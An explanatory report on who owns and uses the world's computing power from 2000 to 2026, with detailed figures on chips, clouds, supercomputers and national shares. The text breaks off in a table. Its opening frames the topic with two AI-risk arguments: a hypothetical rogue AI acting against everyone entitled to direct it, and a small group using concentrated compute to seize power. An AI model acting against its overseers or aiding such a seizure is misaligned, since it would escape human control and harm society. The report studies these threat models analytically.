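# Who Owns the World's Computing Power, 2000 to 2026, and What It Means for AI Risk

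## What it means to own computing power

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of machines to carry out calculations. Its distribution became a political issue only when artificial intelligence turned out to need so much of it. Building an AI model takes compute, and so does each use of the model. In 2000, most of the world's general-purpose computing capacity was in homes and offices. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 five American companies owned 71% of the capacity of the world's AI chips. These two facts concern different kinds of machines, and much of the subject is difficult because it is hard to compare them fairly.

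Compute also differs from the other ingredients of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost, whereas a chip is a physical object with finite throughput. Capacity that one party is using is unavailable to others. It therefore makes sense to ask who has the compute, and two arguments about the dangers of AI depend on the answer.

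According to the defender argument, many people, firms and governments would use their own AI to detect and block attacks and repair the damage. The attacker could be a rogue AI, meaning one that acts against the wishes of everyone entitled to direct it, or an AI that a criminal misuses. The defenders can contain it because together they hold far more compute.

According to the concentration argument, whoever controls most of the compute can run more and better AI than everyone else combined. They could use it in place of the soldiers, officials and staff whose cooperation a seizure of power has always required. A few people at the top of a company or government could then take control, and the rest of society would be unable to stop them.

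### Peak speed and useful work

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Engineers call operations on numbers with decimal points floating-point operations, and they measure a machine's speed by how many it performs per second (FLOP/s). AI chips can handle numbers of different lengths. A 16-bit number records a value more precisely than an 8-bit number, but halving the length usually doubles the speed, so a speed figure is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the numbers used.

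Analysts compare different AI chips by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Nvidia's datasheet lists the H100's 8-bit speed as 3,958 trillion operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips zeros that fall in a fixed pattern. The datasheet gives half that speed without sparsity, or about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, which is one H100-equivalent (H100e). To convert a fleet, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. A Google TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy, since it is based on paper specifications.

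AI chips are used for training and inference. Training builds a model by processing vast amounts of data and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A large training run needs thousands of chips working together. Inference is running the model, usually once it is finished, for instance to answer a question. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in training. Sastry and colleagues estimated that a few dozen chips might be enough to run a single copy of a large model, but popular services need a great many copies. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Training can also include inference. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its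 scores, and producing those attempts is inference. When the developer Reflection AI did this on about 10,500 chips for its Beam model, roughly four in five were doing inference.

Installed capacity is what machines could do at full speed, and effective capacity is what they do in practice. The two differ even under ideal conditions. *Democratizing AI* (2025), a paper on training language models with supercomputers, reports tests in which single processors only multiplied two very large tables of numbers, the task such chips are designed for. A processor from the Perlmutter machine reached 90% of its advertised peak, and one from Frontier reached 65%.

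Real training falls much further short. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually full account of one run, on 6,144 chips over 21.9 days. In steady state the chips achieved 21% of their 16-bit peak, but they took most of an hour to return to that pace after each restart, which lowered the average to 18%. The run recovered from interruptions 103 times, and only 77% of the elapsed time went into steps whose results were kept in the finished model (the remainder includes 1.7 days in which the cluster did other jobs). Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14% of peak. The H100e counts 8-bit operations and the run mostly used 16-bit numbers, so the useful fraction of the cluster's capacity in H100e was nearer 7%. Other developers may do better, and Reflection AI raised the productive share of time to 92% for the last fifth of the steps, after a round of fixes.

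Inference also loses capacity, because fetching data from memory holds up the calculations when a chip generates an answer. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues, 2026) measured how busy one H100 was at each stage of answering. The main calculations kept it about 92% busy on average while it processed a fresh prompt, but only about 9% busy while it generated the answer for between one and eight requests at a time. For every new token (a word or piece of a word), the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, and with few requests it does very little arithmetic on each before fetching the next. The H100 tested could perform about 214 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Handling more requests together helps because one fetch serves them all. But the busy figure can overstate how much useful work the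 chip is doing. With 32 simultaneous requests, the figure was about 72% for one model, although half of every block the chip processed was padding.

Lost capacity does not change any owner's share of computing power if all owners lose the same proportion. It matters when comparing, for example, a data centre that runs day and night with a home computer that is off until the evening.

### Four kinds of control

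Suppose a cloud company borrows money, buys 1,000 H100s and installs them in Finland, in a building that a separate firm operates. It leases the whole cluster for two years to an AI lab in London. The cluster has a rated capacity of 1,000 H100e, or 2 × 10^18 operations per second, and 80 terabytes of fast memory. The chips fill 125 servers. At 10.2 kilowatts each, the figure Sastry and colleagues use, the servers draw up to 1.3 megawatts, excluding cooling. If the lab trains as efficiently as Reflection AI did, it gets about 1.4 × 10^17 useful operations per second from the cluster.

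The cloud company is the owner because it holds title to the chips and decides who gets them when the lease ends. In practice, title can be less clear. A technology company may share a cluster with outside investors through a joint venture, or may have pledged it as security for a loan. If the cloud company in the example stops paying its lender, the lender may take over the 1,000 chips in Finland. Because of such arrangements, Epoch AI assigns chips to owners informally.

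The lab is the user, because it decides what runs on the cluster. It can train a model for six months and then switch to serving customers, and the cloud company couldn't tell which it was doing without monitoring the work. The lab's customers have less control. A hospital that pays the lab for an AI to watch its network depends on the cluster, but the lab picks the model and can end the service.

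Sastry and colleagues note that whoever physically possesses a chip can generally keep others from using it, most crudely by disconnecting the network or the electricity. Here that means the firm that runs the building, and also the cloud company if it manages the servers remotely. An intruder could run programs on some of the chips without owning or leasing them, but only until the operator notices.

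In 2026 Anthropic, the leading lab that makes Claude, had a firm hold on some of its largest machines for only a few months at a time. In May it rented a supercomputer from SpaceX, which had absorbed the rival lab xAI. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported a post by Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, saying that the company "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. It was unclear whether the contract contained any such clause. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described payments of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, under a contract that either side could end on 90 days' notice. Musk then called the arrangement a 180-day lease and said SpaceX might need the machines back if compute became very scarce, as The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal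 to a six-month lease* recounts. By November there were two agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculated from Anthropic's share prospectus that SpaceX could end the first by early April 2027.

Governments can also control chip sales, which takes effect before a cluster exists. In October 2022 the US government prohibited the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations, and it updated the rules a year later. If the buyer in the example had been Chinese, such a rule could have stopped the purchase. It doesn't let the US government control what the London lab runs, and once the chips are in place it mainly affects whether the owner can get the next 1,000. A company that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them abroad. Sastry and colleagues describe one proposed fix, which would require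 cloud companies to identify their foreign customers.

### Who the owners and users are

Five groups recur in the history of compute. Consumers own personal computers, phones and games consoles. Businesses buy servers for their own use, often to keep control of their data. Clouds run large data centres and mostly rent out the capacity. The biggest are called hyperscalers, which in this report means Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, though Meta builds chiefly for itself. Smaller clouds that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are called neoclouds. Governments and universities own research machines, including those at the US national laboratories. Governments outside the US also support "sovereign AI" projects in their national interest, but Epoch AI finds that companies own most of the hardware in these projects.

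The fifth group, the frontier labs, consists of the companies that develop the most capable models, whether or not they own the computers they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use. Google DeepMind is part of a hyperscaler and gets a share of its parent's fleet. SpaceX both develops models and leases out computing power. In a passage of its prospectus reproduced by Willison (2026), the company says it was training its own model, Grok 5, at the Colossus II site while leasing capacity there and at its older site to Anthropic. The cloud companies also rent from one another, and Microsoft provides some of the capacity it rents to its own customers. These roles can change. Anthropic now intends to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026).

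Shares by owner and shares by user are two ways of dividing the same chips. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, and clouds own 70 and rent 30 of those to labs. Adding the clouds' 70 to the labs' 30 counts the rented units twice and leaves none for anyone else, although others own 30. Epoch AI avoids this error by keeping separate tallies, and it credits rented compute to the cloud in its ownership figures. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that a lab may use chips it does not own and may not have access to chips its parent owns.

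### Why a share depends on the measure

Even with owners and users kept apart, a compute share (one party's compute divided by the total) has no single value. Imagine two companies. One owns 1,100 H100s and the other owns 1,000 H200s, a later Nvidia chip with the same 8-bit speed and more memory. The specifications in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* and its companion page *NVIDIA H200 SXM* give these totals:

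| Measure | 1,100 H100s | 1,000 H200s | H100 owner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second | 2.18 × 10^18 | 1.98 × 10^18 | 52% |
| Memory | 88 terabytes | 141 terabytes | 38% |
| Memory bandwidth, per second | 3.7 petabytes | 4.8 petabytes | 43% |

The H100 owner's fleet is larger in H100e but smaller by both measures of memory. Memory is usually the limit when generating text, so the other company could well serve more people for that use.

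The length of the numbers used to measure chip speed can greatly change a comparison of computing power. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that if no AI chips reached China by export or smuggling, the US would hold 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on whether Nvidia's Blackwell chips are rated by their 4-bit or 8-bit speed.

Electricity use is easier to observe than chips, but it overstates the computing power of owners with older hardware because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI's fleet grew roughly ninefold in power between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while Epoch AI estimates that it grew about 17-fold in H100e. Dollar values can also distort comparisons. Epoch AI values an Nvidia chip at what the customer pays, including Nvidia's profit, and a Google chip at what Google pays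 its suppliers, so two equally fast chips can have different prices. Neither price covers the servers and buildings around the chip. The estimates also count chips on delivery, although weeks or months can pass before they run.

The capacity actually free for relevant AI work bears most directly on both arguments, but it is the hardest measure to get. Google also uses its AI chips to choose advertisements, improve search results and serve outside customers, and it does not publish how much capacity goes to each use. That is much of the reason Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100e.

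## From home computers to rented servers, 2000 to 2018

*The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimated how much information humanity could store, send and process between 1986 and 2007. It is the best evidence on where computing power was at the start of the century, but its figures stop just as companies were beginning to rent servers instead of buying them. The records for the following decade are partial, mostly cover data centres, and measure different things.

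### Counting the world's machines

Hilbert and López sorted computers into two groups. The first is general-purpose computers, whose users decide what they do. This group has six families: personal computers (including laptops), servers and mainframes, supercomputers, games consoles, mobile phones and handheld organisers, and pocket calculators. The second is application-specific computers, which do one fixed job inside another device. In this group they counted signal processors (in modems and CD players, for example), microcontrollers (in anything from a microwave to a car) and graphics processors, which draw the picture on a screen.

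For each type of machine, the pair multiplied the number in existence by the speed of one machine, then added up the results. A later analysis, Hilbert (2014), *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by...*, lists 66 subtypes of computer. Because the computers in use in 2007 included many from earlier years, the inventory builds up the stock year by year and counts each year's machines at their own speed. Where data were missing, the pair interpolated between the years they had, and where sources disagreed, they looked for a reasonable middle value. For countries without statistics, they used one profile for rich OECD members and another for all other countries.

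Hilbert and López measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), where an instruction is one basic step of a program. They took speeds from Dhrystone 1.1, a small test program from the 1980s that mostly handles text and whole numbers. In *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (2012), a two-part article on their methods, they acknowledge that they chose it because the figures were available. Other tests had changed too often to compare 1986 with 2007. Supercomputers and graphics processors are usually rated in FLOP/s, so they converted those ratings to MIPS.

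They also warned that their computing estimates were less solid than those for storage and communication, because there is no generally accepted measure of computer performance. MIPS favours some designs over others. It also doesn't account for better software, which can get more done with the same number of instructions.

With those reservations, total capacity rose more than 100-fold, from 1.8 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2000 to 196 × 10^18 in 2007. The capacity of general-purpose computers grew more slowly, from 2.9 × 10^17 to 6.4 × 10^18, or about 22-fold. Hilbert found that the number of these machines rose by about 10% a year and the speed of the average machine by about 42%. After seven years there were roughly twice as many machines, and the average one was about 12 times as fast, so most of the new capacity came from people replacing old computers with new ones.

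### Homes and offices

Personal computers had 86% of general-purpose computing capacity in 2000, but this was fairly recent. In 1986 pocket calculators had the largest share, at 41%. Servers and mainframes did 89% of the computing that year if one counts only the hours when machines were in use, so computing power was concentrated in institutions before it spread to people's desks and homes.

By 2007 games consoles and phones had taken part of the PC's share. PC capacity had still grown about 17-fold since 2000.

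| Type of machine, 2007 | Share of installed capacity | Share of effective capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 66% | 52% |
| Games consoles | 25% | 20% |
| Mobile phones and organisers | 6% | 13% |
| Servers and mainframes | 3% | 11% |
| Supercomputers | 0.3% | 4% |
| Pocket calculators | 0.03% | 0% |

The two columns differ because some machines work longer hours. To get effective capacity, Hilbert and López multiplied each type's installed capacity by the part of the day in which people used it. Suppose all the general-purpose machines of 2007 had 1,000 units of capacity between them. Servers had 30 of those units and were in use a third of the time, so they delivered about 10. If that was 11% of the total, all machines together delivered about 90. PCs had 660 units but supplied only 52% of the 90, or about 47, which means the average PC was in use for less than two hours a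 day. Supercomputers had 3 units and ran almost around the clock. (Some accounts give supercomputers 0.03% of installed capacity, but that figure belongs to pocket calculators. Supercomputers would otherwise have delivered roughly ten times what they could do at full speed.)

Even the second column probably understates servers and supercomputers. It counts a PC as fully used while its owner reads an email, although the processor is then nearly idle. The 2012 article notes that this overstates the use of devices such as phones, which are often on but doing little, relative to supercomputers, which work hard whenever they run. No statistics existed on how busy each kind of machine was. By this generous measure, the world used between 6% and 9% of its general-purpose capacity from 1986 to 2007. Volunteer computing projects tried to use some of the rest.

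These shares are by type of machine, so they only partly show who owned the capacity. Consumers owned almost all consoles and phones, which gives them at least 31% of installed capacity in 2007. If they had also owned every PC, their share would have been 97%. The true figure lies between the two, because many PCs were in offices and the inventory does not separate these from home PCs. The 3% for servers includes the machines of banks, ministries and universities as well as those of Google and Amazon, but it is so small that nobody could have acquired a large share of the world's general-purpose computing in 2007 by buying servers.

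### The graphics chips

All of these percentages leave out most of the computing capacity in 2007. In Hilbert and López's count, general-purpose computers' share of the total fell from 41% in 1986 to about 16% in 2000 and 3% in 2007. Almost all the rest in 2007 was in graphics processors, which had 97% of application-specific capacity and therefore about 94% of the total.

Graphics processors improved faster than general-purpose processors because drawing a picture involves doing the same simple calculation for many points at once, so chip designers could keep adding small calculating units that worked side by side. From 2000 to 2007, the average speed of an application-specific chip rose 81% a year, against 42% for general-purpose machines, and Hilbert attributes this mainly to graphics.

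The 3% is a rough estimate. Hilbert and López counted only three of the many kinds of application-specific chip, so the true share of general-purpose machines was lower still. On the other hand, the graphics total depends on converting FLOP/s into instructions, and a graphics processor that can do a billion multiplications cannot run a billion steps of an ordinary program. Hilbert and López left application-specific chips out of the general-purpose group because users could not change what the chips did.

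That reason looks weaker now, because the H100 and its relatives descend from graphics processors, and training an AI model consists largely of the repetitive arithmetic these chips do well. In 2007 people were already connecting games consoles as cheap substitutes for supercomputers. For the history of AI, the graphics chips may be the more relevant part of the inventory. Including them would probably not have made ownership in 2007 look more concentrated, though, because most of them were in ordinary personal computers.

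### Renting instead of buying

A company that needed a server in 2000 usually bought one and kept it on its own premises. Some companies put their servers in a "colocation" centre, a building whose operator rents out space, power and cooling. In either case the company owned the machine and decided what ran on it.

Amazon began to separate owning computers from using them in August 2006, when it started renting out servers at ten cents an hour for the basic size. Customers rented virtual machines, which are slices of a real server that behave like separate computers. A start-up could rent 100 of them for an afternoon without buying any servers.

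By 2014 much of the internet depended on rented servers. Vipul Naik, who compiled notes that year on the world's computing, lists Dropbox, Quora and Reddit among Amazon's customers. Quora and Reddit both went down when Amazon's service failed in April 2011, and another failure in August 2013 stopped Instagram and Vine. Naik also describes how, in November 2013, a company called Cycle Computing assembled a temporary cluster from Amazon's servers so that a client could search through 205,000 chemical compounds. The cluster had a peak speed of about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, equivalent to a respectable supercomputer. The job took 18 hours and cost $33,000, and the client had no hardware to sell or maintain afterwards.

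A group of energy researchers including Eric Masanet and Jonathan Koomey modelled the world's data centres by type and region. In their results, as Boyden's *Data centres in a new light* reports them, smaller traditional centres did 79% of data-centre computing in 2010, and most of their owners were not technology firms. By 2018, large cloud data centres did 89%. The researchers counted workloads, each roughly one program or virtual machine running on a server. These shares indicate where organisations ran their software, but not how computing power was divided, because one workload can need far more of it than another.

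The market-research firm Synergy Research Group gives a very different picture of 2018. Its *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026) reports that companies' own premises still had 56% of the world's data-centre capacity that year. By the end of 2025 their share had fallen to 32%, while hyperscale operators had 48% and other colocation centres had 20%. Capacity here describes the data centre more than the chips inside it. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Synergy Research Group* (2019), colocation tenants often lease space by the kilowatt, whatever the speed of their servers. Synergy tracks the sites of cloud and internet companies directly but infers the capacity on companies' own premises from hardware sales.

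The two results for 2018 are compatible if cloud companies ran many more workloads on each unit of capacity, and they had good reason to. A business that buys enough servers for its busiest day leaves them underused on most others. A cloud company can fill the gaps with other customers' work. The workload figure is therefore the better guide to who was doing the computing, and Synergy's to who had the facilities. The cloud companies' share of the hardware was also lower than 89%.

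Computing capacity on company premises stayed fairly constant, but its share of the total fell because hyperscale operators grew so fast, according to John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, in CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off*. He expects those operators to have 14 times as much capacity in 2031 as in 2018. Synergy also expects their capacity to more than triple between 2025 and 2031. Together, these forecasts imply that hyperscale capacity in 2025 was at most 4.7 times its 2018 level. If capacity on company premises stayed level over those seven years, hyperscale operators had around a fifth of data-centre capacity in 2018.

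Synergy's hyperscale group includes the five companies this report calls hyperscalers, as well as other large firms in search, social networking, online shopping and games. The number of their sites grew quickly. The International Energy Agency, using figures from the network company Cisco, counted 259 hyperscale data centres in 2015 and expected 628 by 2021, with their share of data-centre traffic rising from 34% to 55%. Traffic is a poor measure of computing power, because streaming a film moves a lot of data but needs little calculation. Site counts are also imprecise, because they treat a single building and a whole campus alike.

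Spending is a better guide than the number of sites to where the new machines were going. Data Center Frontier's *Who are the Data Center’s Industry’s Hyperscale Players?* cites a Synergy count of 439 hyperscale sites, when another firm was tracking 6,100 data centres of all kinds. Yet the 20 largest hyperscale companies raised their capital spending by 43% in 2018, to almost $120 billion. That total includes land and buildings as well as servers, but few businesses with their own server room could have spent on anything like that scale.

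Most of this change would not have shown up in electricity use. The International Energy Agency found that the data centres' total demand stayed roughly flat, because newer hardware did more with each unit of electricity and large sites wasted less on cooling. Outsiders had little other evidence. Koomey complained in UC Santa Barbara's *The World's Data Plan* that a lack of data had for years made data-centre energy use hard to understand, and the companies disclosed even less about their computing power.

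### Early estimates by AI-risk researchers

Naik wrote his notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. He wanted to know how much computing there was, who was doing it and how fast it could expand. He described the notes as a resource for other researchers and said nobody had independently vetted them.

He based his estimate of the world total on Hilbert and López's figure for general-purpose computing capacity in 2007. If that capacity doubled every 18 months, it would have grown 15 to 50 times by 2014, to around 10^20 instructions per second. He also guessed more broadly that computers of all kinds, running at full capacity, could together perform 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s.

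He also tried to estimate how much computing power particular companies owned, which Hilbert and López had not done. He guessed that Google had about 10^17 FLOP/s, relying partly on a 2012 post in which an outsider estimated 4 × 10^16. That would be between 0.01% and 0.1% of the world's general-purpose computing. Elsewhere in the same notes, he put Google's share of all computation at 0.1% to 3%. He found no estimate for Facebook and suggested scaling Google's figure by electricity use. Facebook used 0.7 terawatt-hours in 2012 and Google 3.3, which would give Facebook about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Amazon had said that it stored about two trillion files for customers, but it had published nothing he could use to estimate its computing power.

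These guesses are too loose to support a ranking, but they suggest that the largest internet company had only a small part of the world's computing capacity in 2014. Naik's estimate that Google used about 0.3% of the electricity consumed by the world's computers supports the same conclusion.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, thought Naik's upper figures were impossible. Its *Global computing capacity* checks them against the cost of hardware. The cheapest hardware in 2015 cost about $3 for each billion FLOP/s, or about $1 a year if it lasted three years. Maintaining 10^22 FLOP/s would therefore have cost $10 trillion a year, about 13% of the world's economic output. Naik's upper figure would have cost 13 times that output.

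The group then used the same prices to make its own estimate. The world spent between $300 billion and $1.5 trillion on computer hardware in 2015. At $3 per billion FLOP/s, this would have bought 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Counting three years' purchases gives 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21. AI Impacts lowered the bottom of the range because earlier years' purchases were probably smaller and people often buy hardware that is not the cheapest. It went no lower than 2 × 10^20, since Hilbert and López had already found that much for 2007 and the world was unlikely to have lost capacity since. The final range was 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2015.

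The group wanted the number partly to work out how many human-like minds the world's hardware could run. Estimates of the human brain's computing power differ by a factor of several hundred billion. At the median estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s, all the computers on Earth could have run between 200 and 1,500 minds. At the lowest estimate, they could have run about 50 million.

The range for 2015 implied that capacity had grown by at most 25% a year since 2007, whereas Hilbert and López had found annual growth of 61% in general-purpose computers and 86% in the application-specific chips they sampled. Grace (2016), writing for AI Impacts, said the group wasn't sure why growth seemed to have slowed. Hardware prices might have stopped falling so quickly, or people might have begun to spend less. Growth of 86% a year could hardly have continued, because the 2007 total would have reached about 3 × 10^22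 by 2015, and at AI Impacts' prices the hardware would have cost over a third of the world's output each year.

Part of the answer may be that the 2007 figure was too high. Nearly all of it came from graphics processors, whose FLOP/s had been converted into instructions, yet AI Impacts treated the result as FLOP/s. If the conversion inflated the 2007 total, real growth was faster than it looked. AI Impacts checked that the 2007 hardware was affordable, at about $1 trillion or 1.5% of the world's output, but a total half as large would also have been affordable. The group has since marked its page as out of date and says it may have been inaccurate even for 2015.

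### The missing years

No consistent data series tracks computing power by owner from 2007 to 2019. Hilbert and López covered every kind of computer but grouped them by type rather than owner, and their data stopped in 2007. The workload study runs from 2010 to 2018 but covers only data centres. Synergy's published comparison starts in 2018 and also leaves out PCs, consoles and phones. Naik named owners, but only for a single year and by guesswork. *How are compute assets distributed in the world?*, a question on a forum popular with AI-safety researchers, asked what share of computing power was in personal computers and what share the largest companies owned.

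The old figures also cannot be meaningfully converted into modern units. All the general-purpose computers in 2007 could together perform 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second, which nominally equals the peak speed of 3,200 H100s, about half the number of chips in the cluster that trained Reflection AI's Beam model. But the H100 reaches that speed only on 8-bit arithmetic, and 3,200 of them could not have replaced the world's PCs.

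The move from company servers to rented ones put much of the world's business software in the hands of a few large companies, but it does not show that those companies had overtaken households in computing capacity by 2018. Company-owned and rented servers together made up 3% of installed general-purpose capacity in 2007, or 11% by hours of use. Starting from the 2007 shares, server capacity would have had to grow 22 times as much as PC capacity to match it, and the available figures do not show whether it did. Detailed records by owner resume in 2019, and only for the largest AI machines.

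## Governments and universities lose the largest AI machines, 2019 to 2026

The US Department of Energy owned the largest known AI machine in January 2019, when those records begin. The machine, Summit, was at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It had 27,648 Nvidia chips, needed 13 megawatts at full load and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. Its peak 16-bit speed was about 3.5 × 10^18 operations per second, the same as 3,500 H100s. People used it mainly for scientific research, not for training large AI models.

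According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the largest AI machine was state-owned until at least mid-2023. China's Sunway OceanLight was the largest in mid-2021, and Oak Ridge's Frontier in 2022 and 2023. By June 2024 a Meta cluster of about 25,000 H100s had passed Frontier. By March 2025 the largest was Colossus, xAI's 200,000-chip machine in Memphis. It was 57 times as fast as Summit, cost an estimated $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 American households use. El Capitan, the largest known public machine, was 22% as fast as Colossus.

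### Finding 500 supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues define an AI supercomputer as a system on one campus, with chips suited to AI, that when it opened was at least 1% as fast as the fastest such system. The threshold rose as the fastest systems grew, and by March 2025 a cluster needed about 2,000 H100e to qualify.

To find these systems, the team ran Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day windows, and also searched country by country. The searches returned over 20,000 websites. A language model extracted names and chip counts from them. Removing duplicates left about 2,500 candidates, which the team checked by hand. It also added machines from TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers, and from Epoch AI's records of notable AI models. Two analysts searched in Chinese. The team withheld its method for China because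 websites cited in earlier reports were later censored or replaced with malware.

The dataset included about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and another 225 from before 2019. The team dropped planned, doubtful and duplicate entries, which left 470 for studying ownership.

These supercomputers account for only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The team estimated this share by comparing its chip counts with reported production and purchases. Its counts covered 20% to 37% of all H100s, less than 4% of Google's own chips, about 43% of Meta's H100s and none of Apple's.

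Each system is classed as private, public or mixed. Private systems belong to companies, and public systems belong to government bodies or universities. Mixed systems either have owners of both kinds or are private projects that got more than a quarter of their money from a government. A machine that a university rents from a cloud company counts as private because the company owns it.

### Growing more slowly than the companies

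In 2019 companies owned just under 40% of the capacity in the dataset, and public bodies about 60%. By March 2025 companies had about 80% and public bodies about 15%.

Public capacity did not shrink. Epoch AI calculates from the same data that total public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year and total private capacity 2.7-fold. Over six years, the first rate multiplies capacity by 1.8^6, or 34, and the second by 2.7^6, or 387. Suppose there were 100 units in 2019, 60 of them public and 40 private. Six years later there would be about 2,040 public units and 15,500 private ones. The public share would have fallen from 60% to 12%, even though governments and universities had 34 times as much as before. (The 12% differs a little from the measured 15% because the growth rates are rounded trends and the example leaves out mixed ownership.)

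A climate scientist with access to a national laboratory can therefore do far more than in 2019. But both arguments about AI risk depend on how one party's capacity compares with everyone else's, and by that standard public bodies became much weaker.

Pilz and colleagues attribute the change mostly to money. AI products attracted investment, which paid for larger machines and better products, which attracted more investment. Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government projects, cost about $600 million each, less than a tenth of the estimated cost of Colossus. Governments also tend to build only a few machines for research, while a large technology company may build dozens because it has to serve millions of users as well as train models.

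Universities can rent chips, but few can afford more than a few thousand, even briefly. Pilz and colleagues cite an earlier finding that academic institutions' share of large-scale AI models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023.

### What the search missed

A sample this small could mislead, especially because governments usually publicise their machines, while companies often keep quiet about theirs so that competitors can't judge their plans. This makes the public share look too large. If the sample included every public machine and a fifth of the world's capacity overall, the true public share was about 3%.

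One big machine can also shift the result. Colossus had about 16% of all the capacity in the dataset, but without it companies would still have had 76%.

Any secret military and intelligence computers would bias the result in the other direction, making the public share look too small. Pilz and colleagues don't estimate how much capacity these have. If they counted 20% of private capacity, their figures imply that companies had about 4.9 × 10^21 operations per second in March 2025. To match that, governments would have needed about 24 undisclosed machines the size of Colossus, with about 4.7 million H100s in total. Nvidia had made only 2.5 to 4.5 million H100s by the end of 2024. One secret machine of that size is more plausible, but it would have added only about three percentage points to the public share.

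Some of the computers used for weapons work are publicly known. El Capitan belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, and NNSA (2026) announced two more machines, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos. Any chips that an intelligence agency rents from a commercial cloud are already counted in the private total.

Any large public machines missing from the count are most likely in China. Chinese supercomputer owners stopped submitting results to TOP500 in 2022, after the US sanctioned several of the country's supercomputing centres. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several unlisted "exascale" systems, which perform about 10^18 high-precision operations per second. But such machines can be small by AI standards. OceanLight had the 16-bit speed of about 6,000 H100s, so five more like it would together have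 had 15% of Colossus's speed.

### Shares by country

The US hosted about 70% of the capacity in the dataset at the start of 2019 and about 75% in March 2025. China's share rose from about 20% to 40% in early 2022 and then fell to 15%, though Pilz and colleagues suspect that the peak may only reflect which machines they found. Britain, Germany and Japan, once prominent in supercomputing, had become marginal. These shares are by location, and a machine's owner or user may be in another country.

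*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) also puts the US share of the world's AI computing power in 2025 at around 75%, and the European Union's below 5%. Google alone held about a quarter. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, gives Europe roughly 5%. It puts China at about 5% measured in H100e but 11.5% measured in gigawatts. Both Chinese figures can be right only if Chinese hardware does about 40% as much work per watt as hardware elsewhere.

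Pilz and colleagues put China's share at 15%, three times the more recent estimate of 5%. Part of the gap comes from the number format used to measure chip speed. In their data, the US had 4.8 times China's capacity in 16-bit operations but 7.7 times in H100e, which counts 8-bit speed that many older and Chinese chips lack. The 15% estimate is also older and is based on a sample of known sites, while the 5% is based on estimates of how many chips each owner has.

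Totals from different sources are even riskier to compare than shares. The market-research firm IDC estimated China's entire capacity at 7.25 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second at the end of 2024. Pilz and colleagues list 9.1 × 10^20 for the US a few months later, but that figure covers only the machines their search found. The same search had found only a fifth of IDC's total for China, so the two figures don't show that China had almost caught up.

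The TOP500 list of supercomputers is a misleading guide to who has AI capacity. In the June 2026 edition (TOP500, 2026), seven of the ten fastest machines belong to public research centres, two to the Italian energy company Eni and one to Microsoft. But entry is voluntary, and a cloud company would have to interrupt paying work to run the test. The test also uses 64-bit numbers, which AI rarely needs. Microsoft's Eagle is only about 27% faster than Japan's Fugaku on this test, but nearly seven times as fast in 8-bit operations.

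### Public programmes since 2025

A government that wants more AI capacity has to build it, rent it, attract someone else to build it, or use its legal powers over private companies. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle supplies, is a useful point of comparison for these efforts. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, it was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by December 2025, equivalent to roughly 250,000 H100s.

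| Machine or site | Status | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, US (private) | Running in December 2025 | Over 200 MW, about 250,000 H100e |
| Abilene, full site (private) | Planned for 2027 | 2,200 MW, about 5.1 million H100e |
| El Capitan, US | Running | 30 MW, about 44,000 H100e |
| LineShine, China | Running | 42 MW |
| JUPITER, Germany | Running | 16 MW |
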